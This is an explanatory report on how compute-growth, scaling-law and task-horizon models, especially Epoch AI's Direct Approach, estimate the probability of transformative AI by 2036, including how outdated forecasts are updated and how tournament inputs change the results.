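# What scaling-law, compute-growth and task-horizon models imply about transformative AI by 2036

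## How these models produce a probability for 2036

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Expert surveys have done little to settle when it will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two events sound nearly alike. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites that disagreement as a reason to make its own forecast. Since 2022, several groups have built quantitative models that estimate an arrival date by projecting the growth of computing power, of research methods or of the tasks AI can handle. Many of the dates fall in the late 2020s, the 2030s or the 2040s, so the probability of arrival by 2036 (by the end of that year, unless a source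 uses another cut-off) is a useful way to compare the models.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI system in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A training run's total is the money spent on computation multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million and that each dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

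Methods also improve, so later developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Forecasters call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives an illustration in which one FLOP used with 2025 methods may achieve as much as ten used with 2020 methods. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress by multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

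Suppose that a few years after 2023 a developer spends ten times as much on a training run, each dollar buys twice as many operations, and better methods have cut the computation needed for a given performance to a fifth. Physical computation has then grown 20-fold, to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute, which also counts the better methods, has grown 100-fold, to 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023 terms. That is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters like this unit because it turns multiplication into addition. Here, the factors of ten, two and five are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7 orders of magnitude, which sum to two.

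The base year matters when comparing models. Davidson counts in 2020 methods and Epoch AI in 2023 methods, so the same number of effective FLOP is easier to reach on Davidson's scale than on Epoch's. Measuring requirements in effective FLOP also assumes that some amount of computation, however vast, would have been enough to train the AI in question with the base year's methods. Davidson lists this assumption among the limitations of his framework. Anyone who thinks the old methods lack something essential will reject it and doubt any requirement stated in these units.

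### A requirement, a supply and the date they meet

The models share a skeleton. The modeller first estimates a training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that reaches some milestone, then projects the effective compute that the largest training run will use in each future year. The milestone arrives when the supply passes the requirement. The structure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which set the requirement by comparison with the human brain. Epoch AI writes the condition for arrival in a given year as

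A × I × F > T

where A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I the dollars invested in the run, F the FLOP each dollar buys and T the requirement.

The arrival date then depends on the gap between the largest training run and the compute requirement, and on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest run in 2026 uses 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the requirement is 10³³, and effective compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Growing by six orders of magnitude takes eight years, so the date is 2034. A requirement ten times higher delays the date by 16 months. Halving the growth rate instead delays it by eight years, to 2042. Seen from 2026, the probability for 2036 is the probability that ten years of growth will close the gap.

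Three families of model estimate the requirement and the supply differently. Scaling-law models, such as Epoch AI's Direct Approach, derive the requirement from the regular decline in a language model's prediction errors as training computation grows, and extrapolate past trends to estimate the supply. Simulated economies, such as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, include a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research, so the supply grows faster as it nears the requirement. Task-horizon extrapolations start from the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate (usually 50% or 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and project when that length will reach the length the milestone requires.

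It is hard to say what time horizon the full automation of coding requires. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

Some models combine elements of these families. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to set a requirement in effective compute, then adds research feedback. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, keeps the feedback but leaves out time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Instead of a single threshold, he uses a smooth curve in which the automated share of AI research rises with effective compute.

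### From a date to a probability

If each input has a single value, the calculation gives a single date. That date is either by 2036 or after it, so one run doesn't produce a probability. For example, Davidson gets 2044 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, using a requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods and his best guesses for the other inputs.

A Monte Carlo simulation gives each input a range instead of a single value. It repeatedly draws a random value for every input from its range, runs the model and records the date. The probability for 2036 is the share of runs that give a date of 2036 or earlier. In Davidson's 10,000 runs, 10% gave a date by the middle of 2029, 20% by late 2032, 50% by early 2043 and 80% by 2070, so the probability for 2036 is between 20% and 50%. The single run gave 2044 and couldn't show this spread, in which one run in five gave a date more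 than a decade earlier.

Such a percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, many of which are opinion, so it is not a measured frequency. Epoch AI took several of its ranges from an internal poll, including the one for what it calls perhaps the most subjective input, a multiplier for how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one to tell AI writing from human writing. The percentage also depends on how the draws are combined. Kwa draws his underlying inputs independently, so a slow value for one often offsets a fast value for another and the dates cluster together. Davidson links several of his, so when spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on chips tends to as well. He suspects that he made the links too strong, which would make very early and very late dates too likely. But his procedure never draws a value from outside his stated ranges, which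 makes those dates less likely.

### What the authors themselves believe

A model's output can differ widely from its developers' overall forecasts. Epoch AI warns that the results of its interactive model are not its developers' all-things-considered views. With default inputs, the model gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030. Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach, gave lower figures in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*: 18% before 2030, 34% before 2035 and 43% before 2040. Epoch AI revised the model's defaults after he wrote, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for the revision alone to explain. Barnett allowed for regulation and for the model being wrong. He also used a stricter criterion. In the model, transformative AI arrives once the supply of compute exceeds the requirement, whereas Barnett required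 a visible effect, such as gross world product exceeding its previous yearly peak by 30%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a smaller correction in December 2025. His model's median was late 2030, but he moved his own to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He had made the same kind of allowance for an earlier model and was glad he had. Allowing for unknown errors is sensible, but they could also point towards earlier dates. New evidence did so within a year, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already speeding up AI research far more than their model had led them to expect.

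Many of these forecasts are also conditional. The August 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In 2023 Barnett thought that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if no substantial delay or disaster intervened, and put his median at about 20 years once he allowed for delays. A model that leaves out wars, regulation and deliberate pauses gives something closer to the probability that the milestone *could* arrive by 2036 than the probability that it will.

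### The milestones

Each model stands in for transformative AI with a milestone of its own, and some are much easier to reach than others.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding ("Automated Coder") | AI can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff | AI Futures Project |
| Full automation of AI research | AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete ("Superhuman AI Researcher"), or does 99% of AI research tasks | AI Futures Project; METR |
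| All cognitive tasks | AI could replace people in every task done by brain or by remote work, within a year of organisations making it a priority | Davidson |
| Transformative AI | AI, once widely deployed, brings a change comparable to the industrial revolution | Epoch AI |

The first milestone is automating coding. The practical test in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Automating AI research also requires AI to match the best people at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Automating all cognitive work is broader still, and Davidson assumes that it is somewhat harder than automating research on software and chips. The choice of milestone makes a large difference to the forecast. In November 2026, every forecaster thought a Superhuman AI Researcher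 was likely to arrive during 2027, but they gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Whether transformative AI would come before the automation of all cognitive tasks depends partly on how transformative AI is defined. Davidson sets the training requirement for automating all cognitive tasks at ten times that for transformative AI. If he is right, and transformative AI is defined as a capability, then the probability of automating all cognitive tasks by 2036 is a lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by 2036. Barnett's definition also requires the economy to respond, so if adoption is slow, AI could become able to automate all cognitive tasks before it counts as transformative.

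Forecasters also disagree about whether automating AI research would be transformative. Kwa's simulations show research output rising 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, which he regards as clearly transformative. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, full automation of research sometimes leads to superintelligence within months, but sometimes the acceleration dies away until more computing power is available. A forecast for automated research is therefore good evidence about transformative AI only for someone who has a view on what would follow automation.

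### Updating a forecast that has aged

Davidson and Epoch AI published in 2023, and some of the probability in their forecasts fell on years that have since gone by. The correction is simple. Write F(2026) for the probability the old forecast gave to arrival by the end of 2026, and F(2036) likewise. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, then

P(by 2036 | not by 2026) = (F(2036) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026))

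where the vertical bar means "given". Imagine 1,000 runs, of which 200 arrive by 2026 and 500 by 2036. Events have refuted the first 200. Of the 800 that survive, 300 arrive by 2036, and 300 out of 800 is 37.5%, down from 50%. Now imagine a bolder forecast with 450 runs arriving by 2026 and 600 by 2036. Only 150 of its 550 surviving runs arrive in time, or 27%. The forecast that gave 2036 the higher probability when it was new gives it the lower one now, because it had bet so heavily on the early years.

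The formula accounts only for the fact that the milestone has not arrived, and other evidence may support the opposite adjustment. For example, the AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected. It is better to rerun the model and keep only the runs that fit what has happened. Both 2023 models partly did this. Epoch AI shifted its compute requirement upwards because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, and Davidson redrew his inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development.

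Filtering can also go wrong. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was by then making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, a figure they inferred from a METR estimate for one company, Anthropic. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But even under their most aggressive distribution, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance, so the result rests on a few unusual runs from a model that the new evidence had just cast doubt on. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They then looked for the model's mistake, which seems the right response.

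### Plausible settings and the ten percent question

Because so much rests on judgement, we can ask how far the inputs can move before transformative AI by 2036 starts to look unlikely. Here, a plausible setting is an input value that lies within the range the model's authors give or that a published estimate supports. Kwa, at METR, gives a range of 0.3 to 1 for the exponent that governs how quickly software improvements become harder to find, so 0.9 is a plausible setting, while 1.5 would need support from a published estimate.

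The useful test fixes one or two inputs at plausible values, lets the others vary across their ranges and recounts the runs. Fixing every input would leave a single run, with a probability of zero or one. Kwa ran this test for the median date. With the exponent at 0.9 the median was still 2034, and he concludes that only a high exponent combined with slow automation would move it past 2036. A probability below ten percent is a far stricter standard than a median after 2036, because it requires more than nine in ten runs to miss the year rather than just over half.

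The question is then whether any plausible setting of the inputs leaves fewer than one in ten runs reaching the model's milestone by the end of 2036, counting only runs that had not reached it by the end of 2026. The answer depends a good deal on how many inputs have to change. If two independent inputs each have a one in ten chance of being that extreme, there is a one in a hundred chance that both are. If they share a cause, such as a funding collapse that slows both chip-making and research, the chance could be close to one in ten.

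## Epoch's Direct Approach: from a scaling law to a compute requirement

A model that compares the supply of effective compute with a training requirement needs an estimate of that requirement, because nobody has yet trained a transformative AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) base their estimate on the prediction errors of language models. They estimate how small those errors must become before an expert reader can no longer tell a language model's writing from a human scientist's, then use a scaling law to calculate the training compute needed to make the errors that small. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach.

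### The Chinchilla law

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

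In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test it:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Epoch AI uses central values of 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as more computation allows N and D to grow. The total loss then approaches E, the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose.

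Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of C FLOP allows N × D = C/6. If the developer divides the budget between size and text in the best way, Epoch AI's central values give

reducible loss ≈ 716 × (C/6)^(−0.1535)

Reducible loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes only 30% of it, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times the compute. These calculations and the ones below use Epoch AI's inputs but are not Epoch AI's own.

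### How much text a judge needs

An ideal judge reads a text token by token to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. She starts with even odds and knows the exact probability each source would give to every token. Each token that is more likely from one source shifts her odds toward that source. When the text is human, the average shift toward "human" per token, measured in log-odds, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human writing.

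A model's loss on human text equals the entropy of the text, meaning its inherent unpredictability, plus the same divergence. So if E is the entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence, and it measures how quickly the ideal judge learns who wrote the text.

Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence. A judge who stops at 90% is wrong one time in ten, so her average net evidence on stopping is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. Therefore

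tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

This treats each token as independent evidence, but tokens in language aren't independent. Barnett and Besiroglu recover the formula for long texts by assuming that language is stationary (its statistics don't change as the text goes on) and ergodic (one long enough sample represents the whole).

Epoch calls the average amount of output a judge needs to tell a model from a human the model's k-performance. Its example is a chess program whose moves a grandmaster can tell from another grandmaster's only after 250 moves. Most games end well before that, and weaker play would have given the program away, so it must play about as well as a grandmaster. In Epoch's phrase, indistinguishability implies competence. The converse is not true, because a program can be superb at Go and still play nothing like a person.

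Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as an ideal judge at each step, but by a constant factor less, and so needs that many times more text to reach a verdict. Epoch AI's distribution for this slowdown factor has a median of 53.1, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.84 and 290. A slower judge lowers the compute requirement, because a cruder model can fool her.

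The last input is the length of text over which the model must pass. Epoch AI thinks an AI able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from the real thing would probably be transformative, so it bases the length on that of a scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens. Its 80% interval for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, or up to about 40 papers' worth.

### From a paper to a FLOP figure

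If the median judge needs the 5,600 tokens of a single average paper to reach 90% confidence, and is 53.1 times slower than the ideal judge, the ideal judge needs about 105 tokens. The reducible loss must then be 1.76/105, or about 0.0167 nats per token. Solving the reducible-loss formula for C at that value gives roughly 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

For comparison, the largest training run of 2023 used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that scale the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.12 nats, so the ideal judge needs 15 tokens and the median human judge about 780, or just under 600 words. That seems believable for an attentive reader of a 2023 chatbot, though this is hardly a test of the method.

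The compute requirement changes greatly with the inputs. The table gives it in FLOP with 2023 methods, before any adjustment. The 21,000-token row uses the middle of Epoch AI's distribution for text length.

| Text length | Judge 9.84 times slower than ideal | 53.1 times slower | 290 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 10³³ | 10²⁸ | 10²³ |
| 5,600 tokens (one paper) | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ | 10²⁶ |
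| 21,000 tokens | 10³⁹ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 222,000 tokens | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁷ |

Every tenfold change in text length or slowdown moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, because the loss falls slowly with compute. A modest disagreement about a judge's skill therefore leads to very large differences in the compute estimate. If text length and slowdown vary independently and everything else stays at its central value, the middle 80% of the distribution spans about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's report on biological anchors for a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

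### A soft upper bound, and two adjustments

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound on the compute required. An AI that writes like a scientist for long enough can do a scientist's written work, but an AI might learn to do science long before it can pass for a scientist, or by a method that needs less compute than imitation. It might also transform the economy through work other than science. The bound is soft because the true requirement could be higher if the slowdown factor or the scaling law is wrong.

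Treating an upper bound as a best guess would make the forecast too late, so Epoch AI lowers the distribution. It judges that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models that predict one token at a time remain the dominant approach. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This lowers the one-paper example from about 10³¹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the middle of the distribution from about 10³⁵ to 10³². The largest requirements fall furthest, with 10⁴¹ dropping by more than four orders of magnitude. The fraction 5/7 is a judgement about how loose the bound is, and the scaling law gives no reason to prefer it to another fraction.

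The other adjustment accounts for the fact that the largest training runs had not produced transformative AI when Epoch AI built the model. Those runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and roughly 8% of the unadjusted distribution lies below that. Deleting only that 8% would rule out requirements just below 10²⁵ FLOP and leave those just above it untouched, even though the failure of a run at 10²⁵ is surely some evidence against a requirement of 2 × 10²⁵ as well.

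Epoch AI gets a smooth version by treating the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event. The yearly rate of arrival is proportional to the compute of the largest training run raised to the power 0.3, and it reaches one a year when that compute equals the requirement. The model represents the historical record as eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, all without transformative AI. If the requirement were 10²³ FLOP, the chance of seeing no transformative AI in those years would be only 0.2%. The chance is 22% for a requirement of 10²⁵, 82% for 10²⁸ and 98% for 10³¹. Bayes' rule weights the prior probability of each requirement by this chance, so low requirements lose almost all their probability and high ones barely change. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that they had no principled way to make this update.

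### Is the law right, and does E mean what it should?

The calculation extrapolates the Chinchilla law many orders of magnitude beyond the models it was fitted to. Epoch AI published an expert review of the method by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Sempere is wary of a formula with four free constants, plus E, though he takes no firm view on whether it overfits past data. He expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law will continue to hold, but thinks a forecast that assumes it will is still worth having.

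Even the fit to existing models is in some doubt. Epoch researchers tried to replicate it in April 2024, according to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios. They couldn't obtain DeepMind's data, so they recovered the points from a graph in the paper and found that DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the published law implied an optimum of 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used about 20. DeepMind also claimed a precision that would have required about 600,000 data points, when it probably had around 400. The corrected constants make the forecast dates earlier.

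Epoch AI's model allows for error in the exponents by giving each a standard deviation of 0.05. If both exponents are one standard deviation lower, the one-paper requirement rises from 10³¹ to 10³⁷ FLOP, and if both are one standard deviation higher, it falls to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The constant A matters far less, since adding 100 to it only about doubles the requirement.

A deeper objection is that E may have little to do with human ability, because Hoffmann and colleagues inferred it from the way the loss curve flattens for one kind of model and one body of text, rather than measuring the entropy of text. This objection is partly mistaken, because the method doesn't depend on people's ability to guess the next token, which is poor. The judge only has to compare finished text, and the threshold lies a little above E. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes next-token training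 as matching the distribution of the data, and with enough parameters and data, a flexible enough model should approach the true entropy.

But a model that sees only a limited stretch of the preceding text can't reduce its loss all the way to the true entropy, so its E would include some avoidable error. If E were only 0.02 nats above the true entropy, the median judge would detect even an infinitely large model after about 4,700 tokens, and no amount of compute would let it write a paper of average length undetected. The best reply is that new architectures can lower E, which the forecast would count as algorithmic progress. That may well be true, but the Chinchilla law provides no estimate of how much compute a lower E would save.

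### Which judge should count?

Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating, since a judge who knew that she updated too slowly could estimate the factor and correct for it. He suspects that people also mistake which way some evidence points.

Barnett and Besiroglu offer a second interpretation of the slowdown that partly answers him. The judge may update correctly on the clues she notices but notice only a small share of them, which would require the same amount of text on average. She can't correct for clues she never saw. But the definition of k-performance allows her tools and unlimited time, so a judge with good detection software might come close to the ideal one. With no slowdown at all, the one-paper requirement would be about 10⁴² FLOP.

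The model's ability to do science doesn't depend on who is judging. An ideal judge would detect the model by statistical quirks unrelated to science, such as a slight overuse of certain words, so her test is much stricter than necessary. A human judge ignores most of those quirks, which is the real reason to include a slowdown. But a human may also miss a subtle mistake in a proof, so when a human replaces the ideal judge, indistinguishability no longer guarantees competence and the upper bound becomes even less firm.

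Rare blunders are another problem. Sempere imagines a model whose output is nearly always convincing but occasionally contains a clear tell, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. One tell can push a judge's confidence far past 90%, whereas the derivation assumes that she stops right at that threshold. Sempere expects this mismatch to cause little error. Using the loss may cause more, because it measures how well a model predicts human text and so barely rises if the model occasionally writes a strange sentence that no human would.

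### Papers, science and other kinds of training

Writing like a scientist also differs from doing science, because most science requires observing the world, and a model could write a convincing account of an experiment that never took place. Important papers go beyond the training data, and Sempere wonders whether texts containing new discoveries break the assumption that language is ergodic. A paper also condenses months of work, most of it never written down, into a few thousand tokens.

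One can reply that papers which survive expert scrutiny come from a process that gets the intermediate steps right, so a model that wrote them reliably would have had to learn much of the reasoning. On this view, the requirement is for an AI that can think reliably over the length of a paper. The argument is persuasive for mathematics and theory but weaker for experimental work, where discoveries would still take equipment and time. The wide range for text length partly accounts for unwritten work, since requiring 40 papers' worth of text instead of one raises the compute requirement by ten orders of magnitude.

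DeepMind's scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a scaling law applies only to the distribution of text that the models trained on. But the paper also found that when models use equal compute on different datasets, the loss on one dataset can be predicted from the loss on the other with a shifted power law, which is a power law after subtracting a constant from each loss. It reports that these predictions held at 20 times the compute used to fit them. Scientific text therefore probably follows a scaling law of the same shape but with different constants, and small changes in the exponents greatly change the compute requirement. A factor of 20 is also little more than one order of magnitude, while the one-paper requirement is more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run of 2023.

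Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a right answer instead of for predicting human text. Barnett and Besiroglu leave such training out of their calculation, though they mention that Neumann and Gros found power laws in reinforcement learning too, in 2022. If reinforcement learning reaches scientific competence with less compute, their upper bound is still true but looser. The omission does matter once Epoch AI turns the bound into a central estimate, because the 5/7 adjustment then has to account for every shortcut that developers might find. An AI trained this way may also become easier to tell from a human as it gets better at science, which would make its distance from human text a poor guide to its ability.

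In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett himself thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he had even lower expectations of the existing models. Sempere called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it as an input to other forecasts, even if it couldn't support one alone.

Experiments could narrow the range considerably. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time, paying them for speed and accuracy, and comparing their performance with the ideal judge's. They also suggest calculating the bound for noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Developers have already built programs that mastered these games, so anyone can check whether the bound exceeds the compute those programs needed, and by how much.

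## What the Direct Approach implies for 2036 under different inputs

Converting a compute requirement into a date requires a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model that makes this forecast by extrapolating three trends: spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. The model's median date for transformative AI was initially 2036 and is now 2029, so its probability of transformative AI by 2036 has risen from about one half to well above that.

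### How the supply grows

Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 196% a year, the middle of Epoch AI's current range, the largest training run of 2036 would cost about $80 trillion, or more than half of world output. The model therefore limits spending to a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. The median share is about 0.14%, which was worth $165 billion in 2023 and would be worth about $210 billion in 2036 if output grew by 1.9% a year. The limit takes hold gradually:

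I = limit × (1 − e^(−uncapped spending / limit))

When uncapped spending equals the limit, for example, the model allows 63% of it.

The number of FLOP each dollar buys rises as the best chips get faster and as designers specialise them for AI. Specialisation typically adds 0.1 orders of magnitude a year until the gain reaches 250-fold. FLOP per dollar also depends on how long a chip is worth keeping. In the model, chips are replaced after three years if they improve by 30% a year, and after 12 years if they stop improving. That longer use would quadruple the computation each dollar buys, which makes up for some of the lost progress.

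For algorithms, Epoch AI multiplies the historical rate of progress in computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, by a factor for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI will be. It polled its staff to estimate both this factor and a ceiling at which progress stops. The median factor is about two-thirds, and the median ceiling is about five orders of magnitude beyond the methods of 2023.

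In the model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that A × I × F exceeds the requirement, T. It includes no time for deployment or for discovering how to use the compute.

### From 2036 to 2029

The first version gave a median of 2036, meaning a 50% probability by that year, and a 70% probability by 2050. Epoch AI's code repository for the model, *timelines-direct-approach*, contains fuller results with the same median: 10% by 2026, 29% by 2030, 69% by 2050 and 79% by 2100.

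The current version of the Direct Approach gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI's table has no entry for 2036, but the probability must lie between the 2030 and 2050 figures. Linear interpolation gives 65%. The 2036 figure is probably higher, between 70% and 80%, because the probability rises by about seven points between 2029 and 2030 and must rise much more slowly later.

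Epoch AI records two sets of changes that explain the shift. In July 2023 it began adjusting the requirement downwards because the scaling-law method gives an upper bound. It also replaced its staff's guess about algorithmic progress with the slower computer-vision estimate. In October it raised both growth rates. The range for spending growth rose from 34%–91% a year to 146%–246%, because Epoch AI had switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones.

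A rough calculation shows how much each set of changes matters. It divides the gap between the largest training run of 2023 and the middle of the requirement distribution by the central growth rate of effective compute, assuming chips get 30% faster each year.

| Version | Distance to requirement (orders of magnitude) | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Date from this calculation | Reported median |
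|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 9.6 | 0.79 | 2035 | 2036 |
| After the July changes | 6.6 | 0.71 | 2032 | 2033 |
| After the October changes | 6.6 | 1.02 | 2029 | 2029 |

The journalist Will Henshall (2024) reported the median of 2033 in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* in January 2024, three months after the October changes. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* reported the same median later that year. Nothing that Epoch AI logged after October would move the median from 2033 to 2029. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that both publications used results from between July and October.

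It is debatable whether the October change was an improvement. The model forecasts the largest training run, so the trend for the largest runs seems the natural one to use, but that trend rests on fewer cases. The choice matters much less for 2036 than for the median. The largest run of 2036 would cost about $30 billion with the old growth rate and would reach the limit of about $210 billion with the new one, a difference of less than one order of magnitude.

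The model's published appendix contains outdated inputs and a formula error that would affect anyone rebuilding the model from it. It still has spending growing by an average of 62.7% a year with a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, which gives the old range of 34% to 91%. The higher spending figures in the main text look right, since they fit Ben Cottier's published estimate that training costs have roughly tripled each year. The appendix's rate of algorithmic progress is even older and matches the staff guess that Epoch AI dropped in July. The hardware formula also has "max" where a cap requires "min", which would apply the full 250-fold gain from specialised chips at the start.

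### The years that have already passed

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six AI models, including the two ranked highest on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, which is hard to reconcile with transformative AI having arrived.

The first version of the Direct Approach gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2026 and 50% by 2036. Given that it has not arrived by 2026, the probability for 2036 becomes (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%. The current version gives 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2029, so we have to estimate its value for 2026, and linear interpolation gives 20%. If its probability for 2036 was originally 75%, it is now (75 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 69%. If it was originally 65%, it is now 56%.

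The loss of a fifth of its runs is only weak evidence against the model, because it gave an 80% chance to what happened, not much less than the 99% a sceptic might have given. The next few years will be a harder test, because 46% of the remaining runs have transformative AI arriving by the end of 2030.

There is good reason to think that 69% is still too high. Epoch AI's own update on past training runs reduces the weight on requirements slightly above the compute already used, but the formula does not. Suppose effective compute has grown at the model's central rate, reaching about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026. If we apply the same update to the three years since 2023, a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP keeps about 30% of its weight, while a requirement of 10³² keeps 86%. This shifts probability towards higher requirements and later dates.

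The early dates are also a reason not to take the model too literally. If the compute requirement is just above what was used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the Direct Approach counts transformative AI as arriving within a year or two, even though nobody would have had time to build much with it. Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch AI's researchers tended to expect slower progress than their model predicted.

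### Putting a forecasting tournament's numbers into the model

Epoch AI's growth rates assume that past trends continue. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, tests what happens if they don't. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts spent four months debating and revising their forecasts. Some questions resembled inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar put the answers into the model and left everything else at the defaults, including the whole compute requirement.

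| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Growth in spending (a year) | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| **Median arrival** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| **Probability by 2050** | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| **Probability by 2070** | 76% | 53% | 65% |
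| **Probability by 2100** | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Each result is an average of five runs of the tool. Slower growth in spending did most to delay the dates, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress, while the starting cost hardly mattered. (Hadshar's summary lists a default range of 0.21–0.65 for algorithms, from Epoch AI's July revision. One passage also gives 35% and 46% for 2070, but the tables and a separate check on a subset of forecasters support 53% and 65%.)

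Hadshar gives no value for 2036, though it can't exceed the values for 2050, and we can estimate it by comparing effective compute. The superforecasters' inputs give about as much effective compute in 2036 as the default inputs give in 2028, and the experts' inputs give about as much as the defaults do in 2029 or 2030. The first version of the model gave 10% by 2026 and 29% by 2030, so the tournament inputs imply roughly 20% by 2036 for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The model stays above 10% even with inputs from forecasters who expected the spending boom to fade.

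The superforecasters' growth rates were probably too low. They stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Some teams argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but if Epoch AI's estimate is correct, OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022.

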